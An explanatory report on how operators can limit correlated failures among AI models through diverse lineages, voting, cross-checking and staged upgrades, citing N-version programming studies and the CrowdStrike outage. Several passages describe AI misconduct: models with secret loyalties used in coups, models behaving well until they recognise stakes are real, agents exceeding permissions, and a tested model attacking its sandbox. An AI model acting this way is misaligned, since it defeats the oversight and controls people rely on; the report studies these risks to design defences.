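The choice of baseline also matters for a result about forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models probably knew from training. By the usual formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent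 ones, while Spiro gives a figure of 1.3.

The correlation overstates how similar the models' judgements are, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters pick unrelated numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 for events that happen half the time, both will be about 0.5 too low whenever the event happens and about 0.5 too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research, and a fair comparison would need the humans and models to answer the same questions.

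The three models did share a bias toward "yes", overestimating its chance by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters tended to go wrong on the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, but it is a reason not to assume that a human reviewer will fail independently of the model. The human crowd was still far more accurate than any of the three models.

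### Limits on training models to fail separately

A developer might try to train several models that rarely fail on the same input. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, examine mathematically how well this can work when all the models learn from one data set. They consider models that sort inputs into two classes, and define joint error as the chance that every model gets a given input wrong. If three models each had independent data and a 10% chance of failing on some input, all three would fail on it 0.1% of the time.

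Shared data can make that impossible. If a kind of legitimate payment is so rare that a data set of a given size contains one example on average, there is a 37% chance that the data set contains none. In that case, every model trained on it may reject such payments, however many models there are. Reducing that chance to 0.1% takes about seven times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst cases the data must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the joint error one is willing to accept.

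Failures that come from random choices during training are easier to reduce, because a developer can train again on the same data with new random choices. If the training method is stable, meaning that the same random choices usually lead to the same answer even on different data, the joint error falls exponentially with the number of models. But stability requires a lot of data, and giving each model its own portion usually takes less. In an idealised setting without noise, two models trained on separate halves of the data have a better guarantee against joint error than one model trained on all of it and used twice.

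A shared base model also makes joint failure more likely. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes every product built on it fail on a certain input, and the other nine cause no failure. Two products built on independently trained bases will both fail 1% of the time, while two built on the same base will both fail 10% of the time, even though each product's own failure rate is 10% in either case.

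These theorems cover simple classifiers, so they can't supply figures for language models. They do support giving more weight to separate data than to a separate brand, and they explain why a test set should contain rare cases.

### Testing on the operator's own tasks

Leaderboard results come from exam questions, and two models that make the same mistakes in law or chemistry may make different ones in fraud screening. An operator can run its own test as follows.

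1. Sample recent tasks from each function separately, so that the models are unlikely to have met them in training. Add a separate batch of rare or hostile cases, such as new kinds of fraud. Models that fail separately on an ordinary day may still fail together under the same shock.
2. Have people write down the right answers before they see the models' answers, and recheck the key wherever both models contradict it in the same way. Do not leave the marking to a model. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts the mistakes it would make itself.
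3. Run each model several times per task, in the software it will use at work. This separates occasional slips from mistakes that the model makes every time.
4. Fill in the table of joint results and count the shared mistakes. If the answers are free text, decide beforehand which mistakes count as the same.
5. Put several other models of varied origin through the same tasks, and calculate the expected overlap both with and without allowing for difficulty. Jo and colleagues advise choosing the baselines by reasoning about what agreement one should expect, then investigating if they lead to different conclusions.
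6. Multiply the joint failure rate by the daily volume, and compare the result with what the staff can repair. Repeat the test whenever either model changes version.

The test needs many tasks. In the fraud example, 1,000 payments yield only 40 joint failures, so the measured agreement of 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If 10,000 tasks produce no joint failures, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 a day at a million tasks a day.

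### Mistakes and misconduct

The largest gap in this evidence is that shared mistakes may reveal little about shared misaligned conduct. Kim and colleagues, like Tieman and Markou, counted wrong answers to questions. An agent that hides its actions or exceeds its permissions to finish a job may have made no such mistake. Two models could differ in nearly all their factual errors and still break the same rule because both developers rewarded finished work. It is also possible for models with identical arithmetic errors to behave quite differently when they have a chance to cheat.

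An operator can stage such chances, for example by giving each model a payment limit that it could evade, and record the results in the same kind of table. But misconduct may be too rare to produce many joint cases, and a model that recognises the test may behave well until the stakes are real, as in Christiano's account. A low score for shared mistakes therefore does not justify changing a tie from "unknown" to "separate" where joint misconduct would do the most harm.

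## Assigning critical functions to different lineages

Once an operator knows which models tend to fail separately, it has to decide where to use them. Running a second model on every task would be expensive, and most tasks don't justify it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) similarly expected cost to lead most ordinary software projects to duplicate only the functions that could do the most damage.

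### Ranking the functions

An operator can rank its functions by how much harm would result if a function stopped, how much would result if it went wrong and nobody noticed, and how much time there would be to correct a mistake before the harm became permanent. The illustrative operator's ranking might look like this.

| Function | Tasks a day | Harm if it stops | Harm if it goes wrong unnoticed | Time to correct a mistake |
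|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 890,000 | Moderate: customers wait | Low: usually one customer at a time | Days |
| Fraud screening | 100,000 | High: payments wait or go through unscreened | High: the money is gone | Hours |
| Code changes | 10,000 | Low: developers lose time | Very high: one flaw can affect every customer | Months, unless an attacker finds the flaw first |

The operator needs another model that can take over if the harm comes from a stoppage, but if it comes from unnoticed mistakes, the operator needs a way to detect them, which a spare model doesn't provide. In the table, code changes rank last for harm from stopping and first for harm from unnoticed mistakes, so a single overall score would hide that they need error detection more than a spare model.

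Being able to correct a mistake helps only if the operator discovers it in time. If a bank can recall a payment for two hours but reviews its screening once a week, it will almost always discover a mistake too late to recall the payment.

The operator should also rank a function by what the model could do with its access, whatever the model's official job is. A customer-service model that can issue refunds should be ranked with payments. To fill in the table, the operator can ask the people who run each function what would happen after an hour, a day and a week without the model, and what would happen if 1% of its output had been wrong for a month. For code changes, that would mean about 3,000 flawed ones.

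### Voting

In a vote, several models do the same task, and software accepts the answer that most of them give. CSIRO's *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, also describes two variations, in which the software accepts only a unanimous answer or a person reviews the different answers and decides.

Voting protects against a mistake or an unwanted aim that only one model has. If one model in a group of three goes down, the other two can carry on, but they can no longer settle a disagreement. Voting does not protect against mistakes that most of the models share, and the operator can't detect these at the time because the log shows a clear majority. Disagreement is the only warning the operator can see, so if one model starts to disagree much more often than before, someone should review those cases before assuming that the majority is right.

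Voting between lineages suits tasks with few possible answers, such as releasing or holding a payment. Two correct programs rarely match line by line, so the voting software would have to run both and compare the results. That software can also fail, and Knight and Leveson noted that redundancy can make a system less reliable by adding components.

Two models can't produce a majority, but the operator can still compare their answers. Knight and Leveson described two early systems that compared the outputs of two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. The system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, because the crew had backup procedures for landing safely without it. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

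Both systems had a safe state, and so does fraud screening, because the operator can hold the payment. If the two screeners in the worked example handled 100,000 payments a day, staff would have to review 15,200 disagreements a day. If staff settled all of these correctly, the 2,800 mistakes that both screeners made would still get through, compared with 10,000 mistakes with the better model alone.

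### One model checking another

One model can do the work and another can check it before it takes effect. This suits code, where many answers can be right, and the operator can save money by checking only the riskiest tasks. But unlike a voter, the checker sees the other model's answer, so it may accept a plausible mistake, especially one it would have made itself.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily code changes contain a flaw, and the checker misses 30 of those flaws because they come from misconceptions that both models share. If it catches 80% of the other 70, 14 of them get through along with the 30 shared ones, for a total of 44. Catching 95% of the 70 would reduce the total to about 34, and catching all of them would reduce it to 30.

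Checking reduces unnoticed mistakes but makes the function more vulnerable to outages, because when the checker is down, work must either wait or go through unchecked. A failing checker is also hard to spot, because it reports fewer problems, which looks like an improvement in the other model. The operator can tell the difference by planting known flaws in test tasks and counting how many the checker catches.

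### Different models for different work

Giving each function its own model, or splitting one function among several models, limits how much work a single failure can affect. But no model checks another's work, so this doesn't reduce mistakes within each part, and each model has to be good enough on its own.

How a failure shows up depends on how the operator divides the work. If the operator randomly assigns each customer to one of two models, the two groups are comparable, and a jump in complaints from one group points to its model. If one model serves customers and the other screens payments, the operator can't make that comparison. CSIRO suggests using different models in different contexts, such as geographical regions. That can improve quality if each model suits its region, but it makes it harder to tell whether a difference in complaints comes from the model or the customers.

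### A second model standing by

A standby model reduces the harm from outages, government orders and known faults that don't affect both models. It doesn't reduce the harm from unnoticed mistakes, because nobody switches away from a model that seems to be working.

Operators often discover only when they switch to a standby that its connections have expired or that it can't handle the load. A second model that already does part of the work is less likely to have such hidden faults. If two lineages share customer service, for example, each can be the other's standby, provided it has enough spare capacity to take over the whole function.

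### The effect of shared causes

If two models do or check the same task, the protection depends on how often both fail. Suppose each model fails on a fraction p of tasks, and a fraction β of those failures has a shared cause that makes both fail at once. Both then fail from shared causes on βp of the tasks. Each also fails for reasons of its own on (1 − β)p of the tasks. If these separate failures are independent, they coincide on the square of that fraction, so:

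joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1% and β is 0.3, this gives:

0.3 × 0.01 + (0.7 × 0.01)² = 0.003 + 0.000049 ≈ 0.3%

Without shared causes, the joint failure rate would be only 0.01%. At 100,000 payments a day, that would mean 10 joint failures instead of about 305.

Shared causes account for 300 of the 305, so adding a third or fourth model with the same weaknesses would hardly help. The operator needs models that have less in common or that fail less often. If spending the same money on better instructions and testing cut one model's failure rate from 1% to 0.3%, that model alone would protect against mistakes as well as adding a second model would, but the operator would still have no protection against an outage.

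A β of 0.3 is realistic for the two fraud screeners in the worked example. One failed on 10% of the payments and the other on 12%, and they failed together on 4%. If p is their average failure rate, 11%, the formula gives a β of about 0.31. But β could be close to 1 for a new kind of fraud.

### Testing votes on written programs

Engineers have studied this problem for decades in *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on the result. Some supporters hoped voting would make up for less reliable individual programs. That depends on the programs failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested.

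In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All the programs then ran on one million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a recalculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Students who had never discussed the work made the same mistakes. For example, more than one overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

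Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent products and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases and were then run on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

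The most common mistake again involved geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Using different products gave little protection. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of same-product pairs and 55% of different-product pairs.

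Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failing on an input if at least two of its members failed. Single programs averaged 387 failures, and groups averaged 131. However, more than half of the single programs never failed, so the averages depend heavily on a few bad ones.

One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173 failures. A program that bad has only about a one in eight chance of passing the 200-case screening, and another 1,000 cases would almost certainly have exposed it. Better testing could therefore have achieved much of what voting did. Neither testing nor voting would necessarily have removed the shared mistake. About 32% of the groups failed at least once, and those that did averaged 416 failures, close to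 the maximum of 419 for any group.

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' had, but this doesn't show that agents write more reliable code than people. The Shape of Code points out that later studies of human programmers also found much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment did, probably because the 1986 subjects were students.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting on a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming contest problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%.

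When all the programs in a group came from one model, the fraction fell to 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. Using several programming languages helped less than using several models, and varying the prompt style made almost no difference. An operator that asks one model for a second opinion under different instructions should therefore not expect much protection.

The absolute gains were small, with average reliability rising from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a group of five. No mixture beat the best single model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. For an operator worried only about mistakes, these results are good evidence for buying the best model and testing it well. However, the experiment did not include the most capable models of its time, and the comparison may be different for them.

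Nogueira and colleagues also examined *edge cases*, inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. The overlap between failures, on a scale where 0 means independence, rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. Much of that rise may be due to the number of tests, because the scale gives higher scores when there are more tests and there were about twice as many for edge cases. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that models fail more independently under difficult conditions.

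When the researchers inspected individual programs, they found that 34 faulty programs for one problem failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them failed because of the same misconception. Two models can therefore seem to fail independently in a test and still share a weakness that later makes them fail together.

Both experiments may understate the value of voting, because a group counted as failing even if its wrong members gave different wrong answers. In practice, the software would often find no majority in those cases and could pass the task to a person.

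### People and models as partners

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs written by models with programs people submitted to a contest website before language models were in common use. They counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed, which is like letting either of two fraud screeners stop a payment.

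Pairs with one model-written and one human-written program did best in most of the comparisons, but the results depended on the task. On one task, programs had to decide whether a number divides the factorial of another (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). In groups where the average program failed once in 100,000 inputs, a pair of model-written programs failed 119 times less often than a single program, a pair of human-written programs 212 times less often, and a mixed pair 407 times less often. On a second task, at the same average failure rate, human pairs failed 2,093 times less often than a single program and model pairs 1,206 times less often. On a third, where the average program failed once in 10,000 inputs, model pairs failed 3,345 times less often and human pairs 168 times less often.

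These factors are much larger than the gains from voting, but they apply to random pairs from large collections of mostly correct programs. Suppose one program in 100 has a certain fault and the others have none. Both members of a random pair will have the fault only once in 10,000 draws, so pairs will fail 100 times less often than single programs. But an operator chooses one pair and keeps it, and if both programs have the fault, the second gives no protection against it. Almeida and colleagues also warn that the most extreme figures may be inflated because one kind of fault dominates once only the best programs remain.

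The success of mixed pairs suggests that the best system to pair with an AI model isn't always another AI model. The operator in the example could keep its old rule-based fraud software, written by people, and hold any payment that either the software or the model flags as suspicious.

All of these experiments tested written programs rather than live agents. A program normally gives the same answer for the same input, while an agent chooses its steps as it works, uses tools, and may do the same task differently the next day. The evidence therefore applies most directly to the operator's code changes and only loosely to its other functions. It also covers only mistakes, since Ron and colleagues did not test whether several versions would help with other problems, such as a network outage.

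### Several suppliers for government AI

The programmers in these experiments all wanted their programs to work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers what could happen if someone corrupted a model on purpose. It examines how a small group might use AI much more capable than today's to seize control of a country.

The head of an AI company could give its models a *secret loyalty* by training them to serve that person while appearing to serve the public. If the government and military used only those models, every system could turn against them at once. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers and never rely on a single provider for military AI. A provider that had corrupted its models should then control too few systems to carry out a coup.

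If all arms manufacturers use models from one AI developer to design and pilot their weapons, that developer could corrupt every weapon, however many manufacturers there are. Forethought therefore wants multiple arms manufacturers and different AI developers supplying their models. It also argues that if several developers have models of similar ability, those models can monitor one another in the most dangerous settings.

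An institution that buys AI from several suppliers may still depend on one model. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military has AI advisers from several suppliers, but most officers use the same one because it is the best. Conspirators hack it and have it tell officers that a coup has already succeeded, so nobody resists. To prevent this, a government would have to require officers to use different models, even if they preferred the best one.

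Forethought also gives reasons to doubt that dividing the supply would be enough. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so a provider with a quarter of a country's military systems might have enough to stage one. Concentrating development in one project could also improve security and reduce the pressure to race, although Forethought thinks the risk of coups counts against it.

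Forethought's later *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* concentrates on rules and oversight. It recommends putting rules for government AI into the annual US defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. The government would also have to keep comprehensive logs of its AI use, and software would alert oversight bodies to suspicious behaviour. The paper does not repeat the rule about several providers, and its closest suggestion is that any government-led AI project should guarantee access in a way that keeps one company from controlling the whole system.

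*AI-Enabled Coups* also describes a danger that using several providers does not remove. A model with no hidden aim might still obey a commander who is staging a coup, and four models that all obeyed the same commander would be no safer than one. The paper therefore combines its rule on providers with a limit on how many military AI systems any one person can command. A company faces a smaller version of this problem if one employee can change the instructions of all its models.

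### The chance that at least one model is untrustworthy

Every additional lineage is also another opportunity to let in a bad one. Suppose each of four lineages has an independent 5% chance of being untrustworthy, perhaps because it has a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one is untrustworthy is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

The chance that all four are untrustworthy is:

0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

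With a single lineage, both chances are 5%. The portfolio makes it almost four times as likely that the operator has at least one untrustworthy model, but nearly rules out that all its models are untrustworthy. A similar concern exists in physical security. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about guarding US nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, argues that more security forces may produce less security. One way this could happen is that every new guard is another person who might help a thief.

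Which figure matters more depends on how many untrustworthy models it would take to do irreparable harm. If one is enough, the 18.5% matters more. One can easily be enough when different models do different parts of the work. If four agents can all change the company's live software, any one of them could install a backdoor. One bad model is also enough if a payment goes through as soon as any model approves it. If every model must approve a payment, one bad model can stop all payments.

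The chance is lower if harm requires several models to take part. In a vote among three lineages, at least two must be untrustworthy to control the result, and the chance of that is about 0.7%. If one model checks another, the chance that both are untrustworthy is 0.25%, although an honest checker may still miss what a dishonest model has done. With a standby, the chance is 5%, because only the current model can cause harm as long as the standby has no access to the operator's systems before the switchover.

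Dividing the work among four lineages replaces a 5% chance of losing all of it with an 18.5% chance of losing at least a quarter. This is a good exchange for an operator that can recover from losing a quarter of its work. If that loss would ruin the operator, dividing the work makes ruin almost four times as likely.

The figure of 6 in a million also holds only if the lineages' risks are independent. Suppose 30% of each lineage's risk comes from a shared cause, such as similar training methods that encourage the same unwanted aim. The chance that all four are untrustworthy then rises to about 1.5%, some 2,400 times as high. The chance that at least one is untrustworthy falls only to about 14.6%, so the operator loses most of the protection from using several lineages but keeps most of the added risk.

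No practical test could confirm a figure as low as 6 in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Even the 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how likely a given AI lineage is to be untrustworthy.

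### A possible assignment

The operator in this example can reduce the danger from a single bad model by limiting what each model can do. For customer service, it could randomly assign each customer to one of two lineages, with enough spare capacity for either to serve everyone. Neither lineage could issue refunds above a small amount or read the other's records. A bad model could still mislead its own customers, but a rise in their complaints might expose it.

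For fraud screening, models from two lineages could assess each payment separately, and staff would decide whenever the models disagreed. Neither model would be able to send money. If one went down, the other could screen small payments alone while large ones waited for a person. The old rule-based software could also stay in use, since it may catch some frauds that both models miss.

For code changes, one lineage could write the code and another review it. A person would also have to approve any change to payments or access rights, because one bad model could do the most damage there. If the reviewer went down, the work would wait, since a delay does little harm here. The reviewer could reject changes but not make them, so an untrustworthy reviewer could delay work or let flaws through, but could not add flaws of its own.

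## Introducing a new generation in stages

When a developer releases a new generation of a model, the operator has to decide how quickly to move each function to it. A higher average score isn't enough reason to move every function at once, because a model that is better overall usually does some tasks worse than its predecessor.

### What upgrades break

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured these losses, or *regressions*, across three successive OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model the same 900 questions 50 times, changing only the model's name in the requests. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

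| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
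| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 averaged higher than GPT-5.4 on every test Xu and Wu used, but it did reliably worse on 5% to 8.3% of the questions. An operator might well see fewer such declines in its own work, because Xu and Wu chose tests hard enough that the models sometimes failed.

Running each question once would have been a poor way to find these losses. When Xu and Wu picked one run per model at random, only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions showed up as a change from right to wrong. Another 88 questions changed from right to wrong, but the full 50 runs didn't confirm them as reliable regressions.

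Some regressions come from the format of an answer. Sol's score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but software that expects an exact format could reject the answer.

The regression rate after an upgrade also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another that made the model work through a list of criteria. When a model works through such a list, a different result at one step can change the final judgement.

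If an operator could predict which tasks an upgrade would break, it could send only those to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) covers possible predictors of these regressions in small open models. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text helped more often. No predictor worked best everywhere, and all of them require access to a model's internal values, which developers of closed models don't provide. Most operators therefore have to find regressions by testing.

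### The stages and their gates

The illustrative operator could introduce a new version in six stages, each ending with a *gate*, which is a decision on whether to continue.

| Stage | What the operator measures | Who may stop it | What sends the new version back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past tasks | Tasks done reliably better or worse in each function; answers the software can't read | The head of any function involved | A reliable loss on a task that the head marked beforehand as essential |
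| 2. Parallel run without effect | Disagreements with the old version; attempts at forbidden actions; speed and cost | Function heads and the security team | Any attempt at a forbidden action; reviewers prefer the old version in most disagreements |
| 3. 1% of all work, taken from customer service | Complaints and repairs, compared with a random group of customers on the old version | Anyone on duty | A new kind of serious failure; a failure rate above the agreed limit |
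| 4. 10% of all work, then the whole of customer service | The same, plus rarer failures and the time needed to return work to the old version | Anyone on duty | The same, or a growing repair backlog, or a failed practice return |
| 5. Fraud screening and routine code changes, each from a small share upwards | Missed frauds; real and planted code flaws | Anyone on duty in either function | More missed frauds or flaws than with the old version |
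| 6. Code changes that affect payments or access rights, one generation later | The new version's record in every other function | The heads of payments and security | A serious failure elsewhere that nobody has explained and fixed |

The operator replays past tasks whose right answers people have checked. Running 1,000 tasks 50 times on both versions takes 100,000 runs, a tenth of this operator's daily volume. The operator could instead run each task five times and then make 50 fresh runs of those that seem to have changed, but it would miss some regressions. Replay works less well for agents, because the record contains only what the old version looked up. If the new version opens a different account, the operator has no recorded reply to give it.

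In the parallel run, both versions receive live tasks, but only the old version's answers reach customers. The new version's answers go to a log, and its tools can read data but not change anything. This stage can reveal in advance that the new version would cost more to run. In Xu and Wu's instruction test, Sol used 36% more tokens per request than GPT-5.5. The parallel run can't show how customers would respond to the new version, since they don't see its answers.

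Once the new version does real work, the operator should choose at random which customers get it, as when dividing customers between two lineages, and keep each customer on one version.

One person should be able to stop a rollout, but expanding it should require two people, including one from outside the team that wants the upgrade. Under this rule, any OpenAI tester who had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update could have halted its launch without measurements to support those doubts.

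*The Impact of Backbone Evolution* warns that returning to the old version after a successful upgrade can cause far more regressions than the upgrade did. In Xu and Wu's mathematics results, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made performance reliably worse on 6% of the questions, but moving back would make it worse on 17%. The operator should save the old version's prompts and restore them with it, because staff may have rewritten them to suit the new model.

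### How long a stage must last

If each task has the same independent chance p of failing in a certain way, the chance of seeing at least one such failure in n tasks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs with probability p on each task, the new version must handle about 3/p tasks to have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, that is about 300,000 tasks. How long this takes depends on how many tasks the new version handles per day.

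| Work given to the new version | Tasks a day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all work | 10,000 | 30 |
| 10% of all work | 100,000 | 3 |
| 10% of fraud screening | 10,000 | 30 |
| 10% of code changes | 1,000 | 300 |
| All code changes | 10,000 | 30 |

An organisation bound by a rule like the US military's 30-day rule for new models would spend the whole period on the first row. For code changes, a 10% stage would take up most of a generation. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 just over a year after GPT-5. The operator can't wait that long at every gate, so for code it has to rely more on planted flaws and human review.

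These figures also assume that staff notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, they need 3 million tasks. And a single failure doesn't show that the new version is worse, because the old one may fail just as often.

Common problems show up much sooner. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of customer-service tasks and the new one on 1.5%. With about 7,700 tasks on each version, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a 1% stage could reveal it within a day. If the new version instead fails on 1.1%, the test needs about 163,000 tasks on each, which would take 16 days.

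### What a small share protects against

Giving a new generation a smaller share of the work delays the discovery of independent failures but doesn't make them rarer per task. Suppose an operator runs a million tasks a day and the new generation fails one task in 100,000. The first failure comes on average at the new generation's 100,000th task, which takes ten days if it does 1% of the work and one day if it does 10%. The operator suffers the same number of failures before recognizing the problem at either share, whether that takes one failure or three.

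Giving the new generation a smaller share of the work does help if failures take time to come to light. Suppose customers report a certain mistake two weeks after it happens. About 1.4 more failures will occur before the first is reported if the new generation handles 1% of the work, compared with 140 if it handles all of it. This favours small shares for fraud screening and code, even though smaller shares make testing slower.

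Staging helps most when one event makes every task fail at once. If the new version misreads all dates after New Year, it will spoil 10,000 tasks that day if it handles 1% of the work, and a million if it handles all of it. The illustrative operator's staff can redo 50,000 tasks a day, so they could repair a day of total failure in one day only if the new version handled 5% of the work or less. Before raising the share above 5%, the operator should check that the old version can take the work back quickly.

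### Failures that appear only in a crisis

The calculation works only if the condition that causes the failure can occur during the stage. Three hundred thousand tasks from ordinary weeks won't show what a fraud screener does during a bank run, and adding more ordinary tasks won't help. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's account would also pass every gate, since a 1% share of the work offers them little reason to stop behaving well.

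An operator can rehearse a crisis with old records or simulated events. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar exercise, run after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks in a simulated setting where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Such tests are worth running, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of, and a model may recognise them as tests.

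Since no gate can rule out this kind of failure, the operator should limit how many functions would rely on the same new model in a crisis. It can hold some functions back a full generation. In the example, the previous generation keeps reviewing changes to payments and access rights until the generation after the new one arrives, and the function moves up one generation only then. The operator should also avoid upgrading two lineages at the same time, so that one of them stays familiar.

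Keeping a function on an older version protects it only if that version lacks the fault, and the operator can do this only until the developer retires the version. If the function later skips a generation, the operator has to test that jump directly. Xu and Wu found that performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of the instruction questions from GPT-5.4 to 5.5 and on 13.3% from 5.5 to Sol. Moving directly from 5.4 to Sol also made it worse on 13.3%, not the 21.6% that the two steps add up to.

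### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the security company's customers could already choose to run the latest version of its program, the one before it or the one before that on different groups of computers. This choice didn't protect them on 19 July 2024, because a different kind of update triggered the fault.

CrowdStrike also sent out *content*, small files that defined the suspicious behaviour the program looked for. Customers had no comparable control over these files, and the company did not release them in stages. At 04:09 UTC it released a content update that crashed Windows computers. The update went to every online Windows computer running version 7.11 or later, so using an older version protected a customer only if that version predated 7.11.

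CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in version 7.11, which the company had released in February. One type of content had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. In tests, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. The software that checked new content had approved the update because it was written for 21 values.

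CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors (the CrowdStrike program on each computer) were online again.

Four earlier releases of the same type of content, in March and April, had worked without trouble. Those months of good service did not reveal the missing value because nothing had yet required it. Testing for a crisis has the same weakness.

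A small first stage would very probably have caught the July fault, though, since computers crashed soon after receiving the file. CrowdStrike has since started releasing content updates in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

### Changes around a fixed model

An operator of AI models can repeat CrowdStrike's mistake by testing a version for a month and then sending an untested prompt to all million tasks at once. The weights would be unchanged, but the model could behave quite differently, as the wolf experiment showed.

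Replacing a model's tools can also cause regressions. Many companies have a search program find documents for the model to use in its answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) identifies which queries get worse results when a new search program replaces the old one, and tests whether keeping some of the old program's results reduces these regressions.

Suppliers also change their filters. OpenAI said before Astra's launch that it would keep adjusting the model's safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If its monitor suspects unauthorised behaviour, ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the action, but a task sent through the API stops. Adjusting the monitor could therefore stop some of an operator's long tasks, or let more of them finish, even if the model version stays the same.

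The rules that route tasks to models need the same care, because one wrong rule could send payment work to a model that has passed only the customer-service gates.

The operator should therefore give each combination of version, prompt, tools, filters and routing its own number, and put every change to a combination through the gates. A small change to a prompt may need only a replay and a short live stage. Urgent security fixes can't wait a month, which is why CrowdStrike distributed its content so quickly. But even in one hour at 1% of the work, the example operator would run about 417 tasks, enough for a 95% chance of seeing any fault that affects at least 0.7% of tasks.

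An operator can't stage a change that a supplier makes on its own servers. But it can send the supplier a fixed set of test tasks every hour and investigate when the results shift. A second lineage from another supplier helps, because an update to one supplier's filters will not normally affect the other's.

### How developers staged access in 2026

Developers also released their strongest models in stages, but chose the first users by need and trustworthiness rather than at random. The developers mainly worried that criminals might use the models to break into computer systems.

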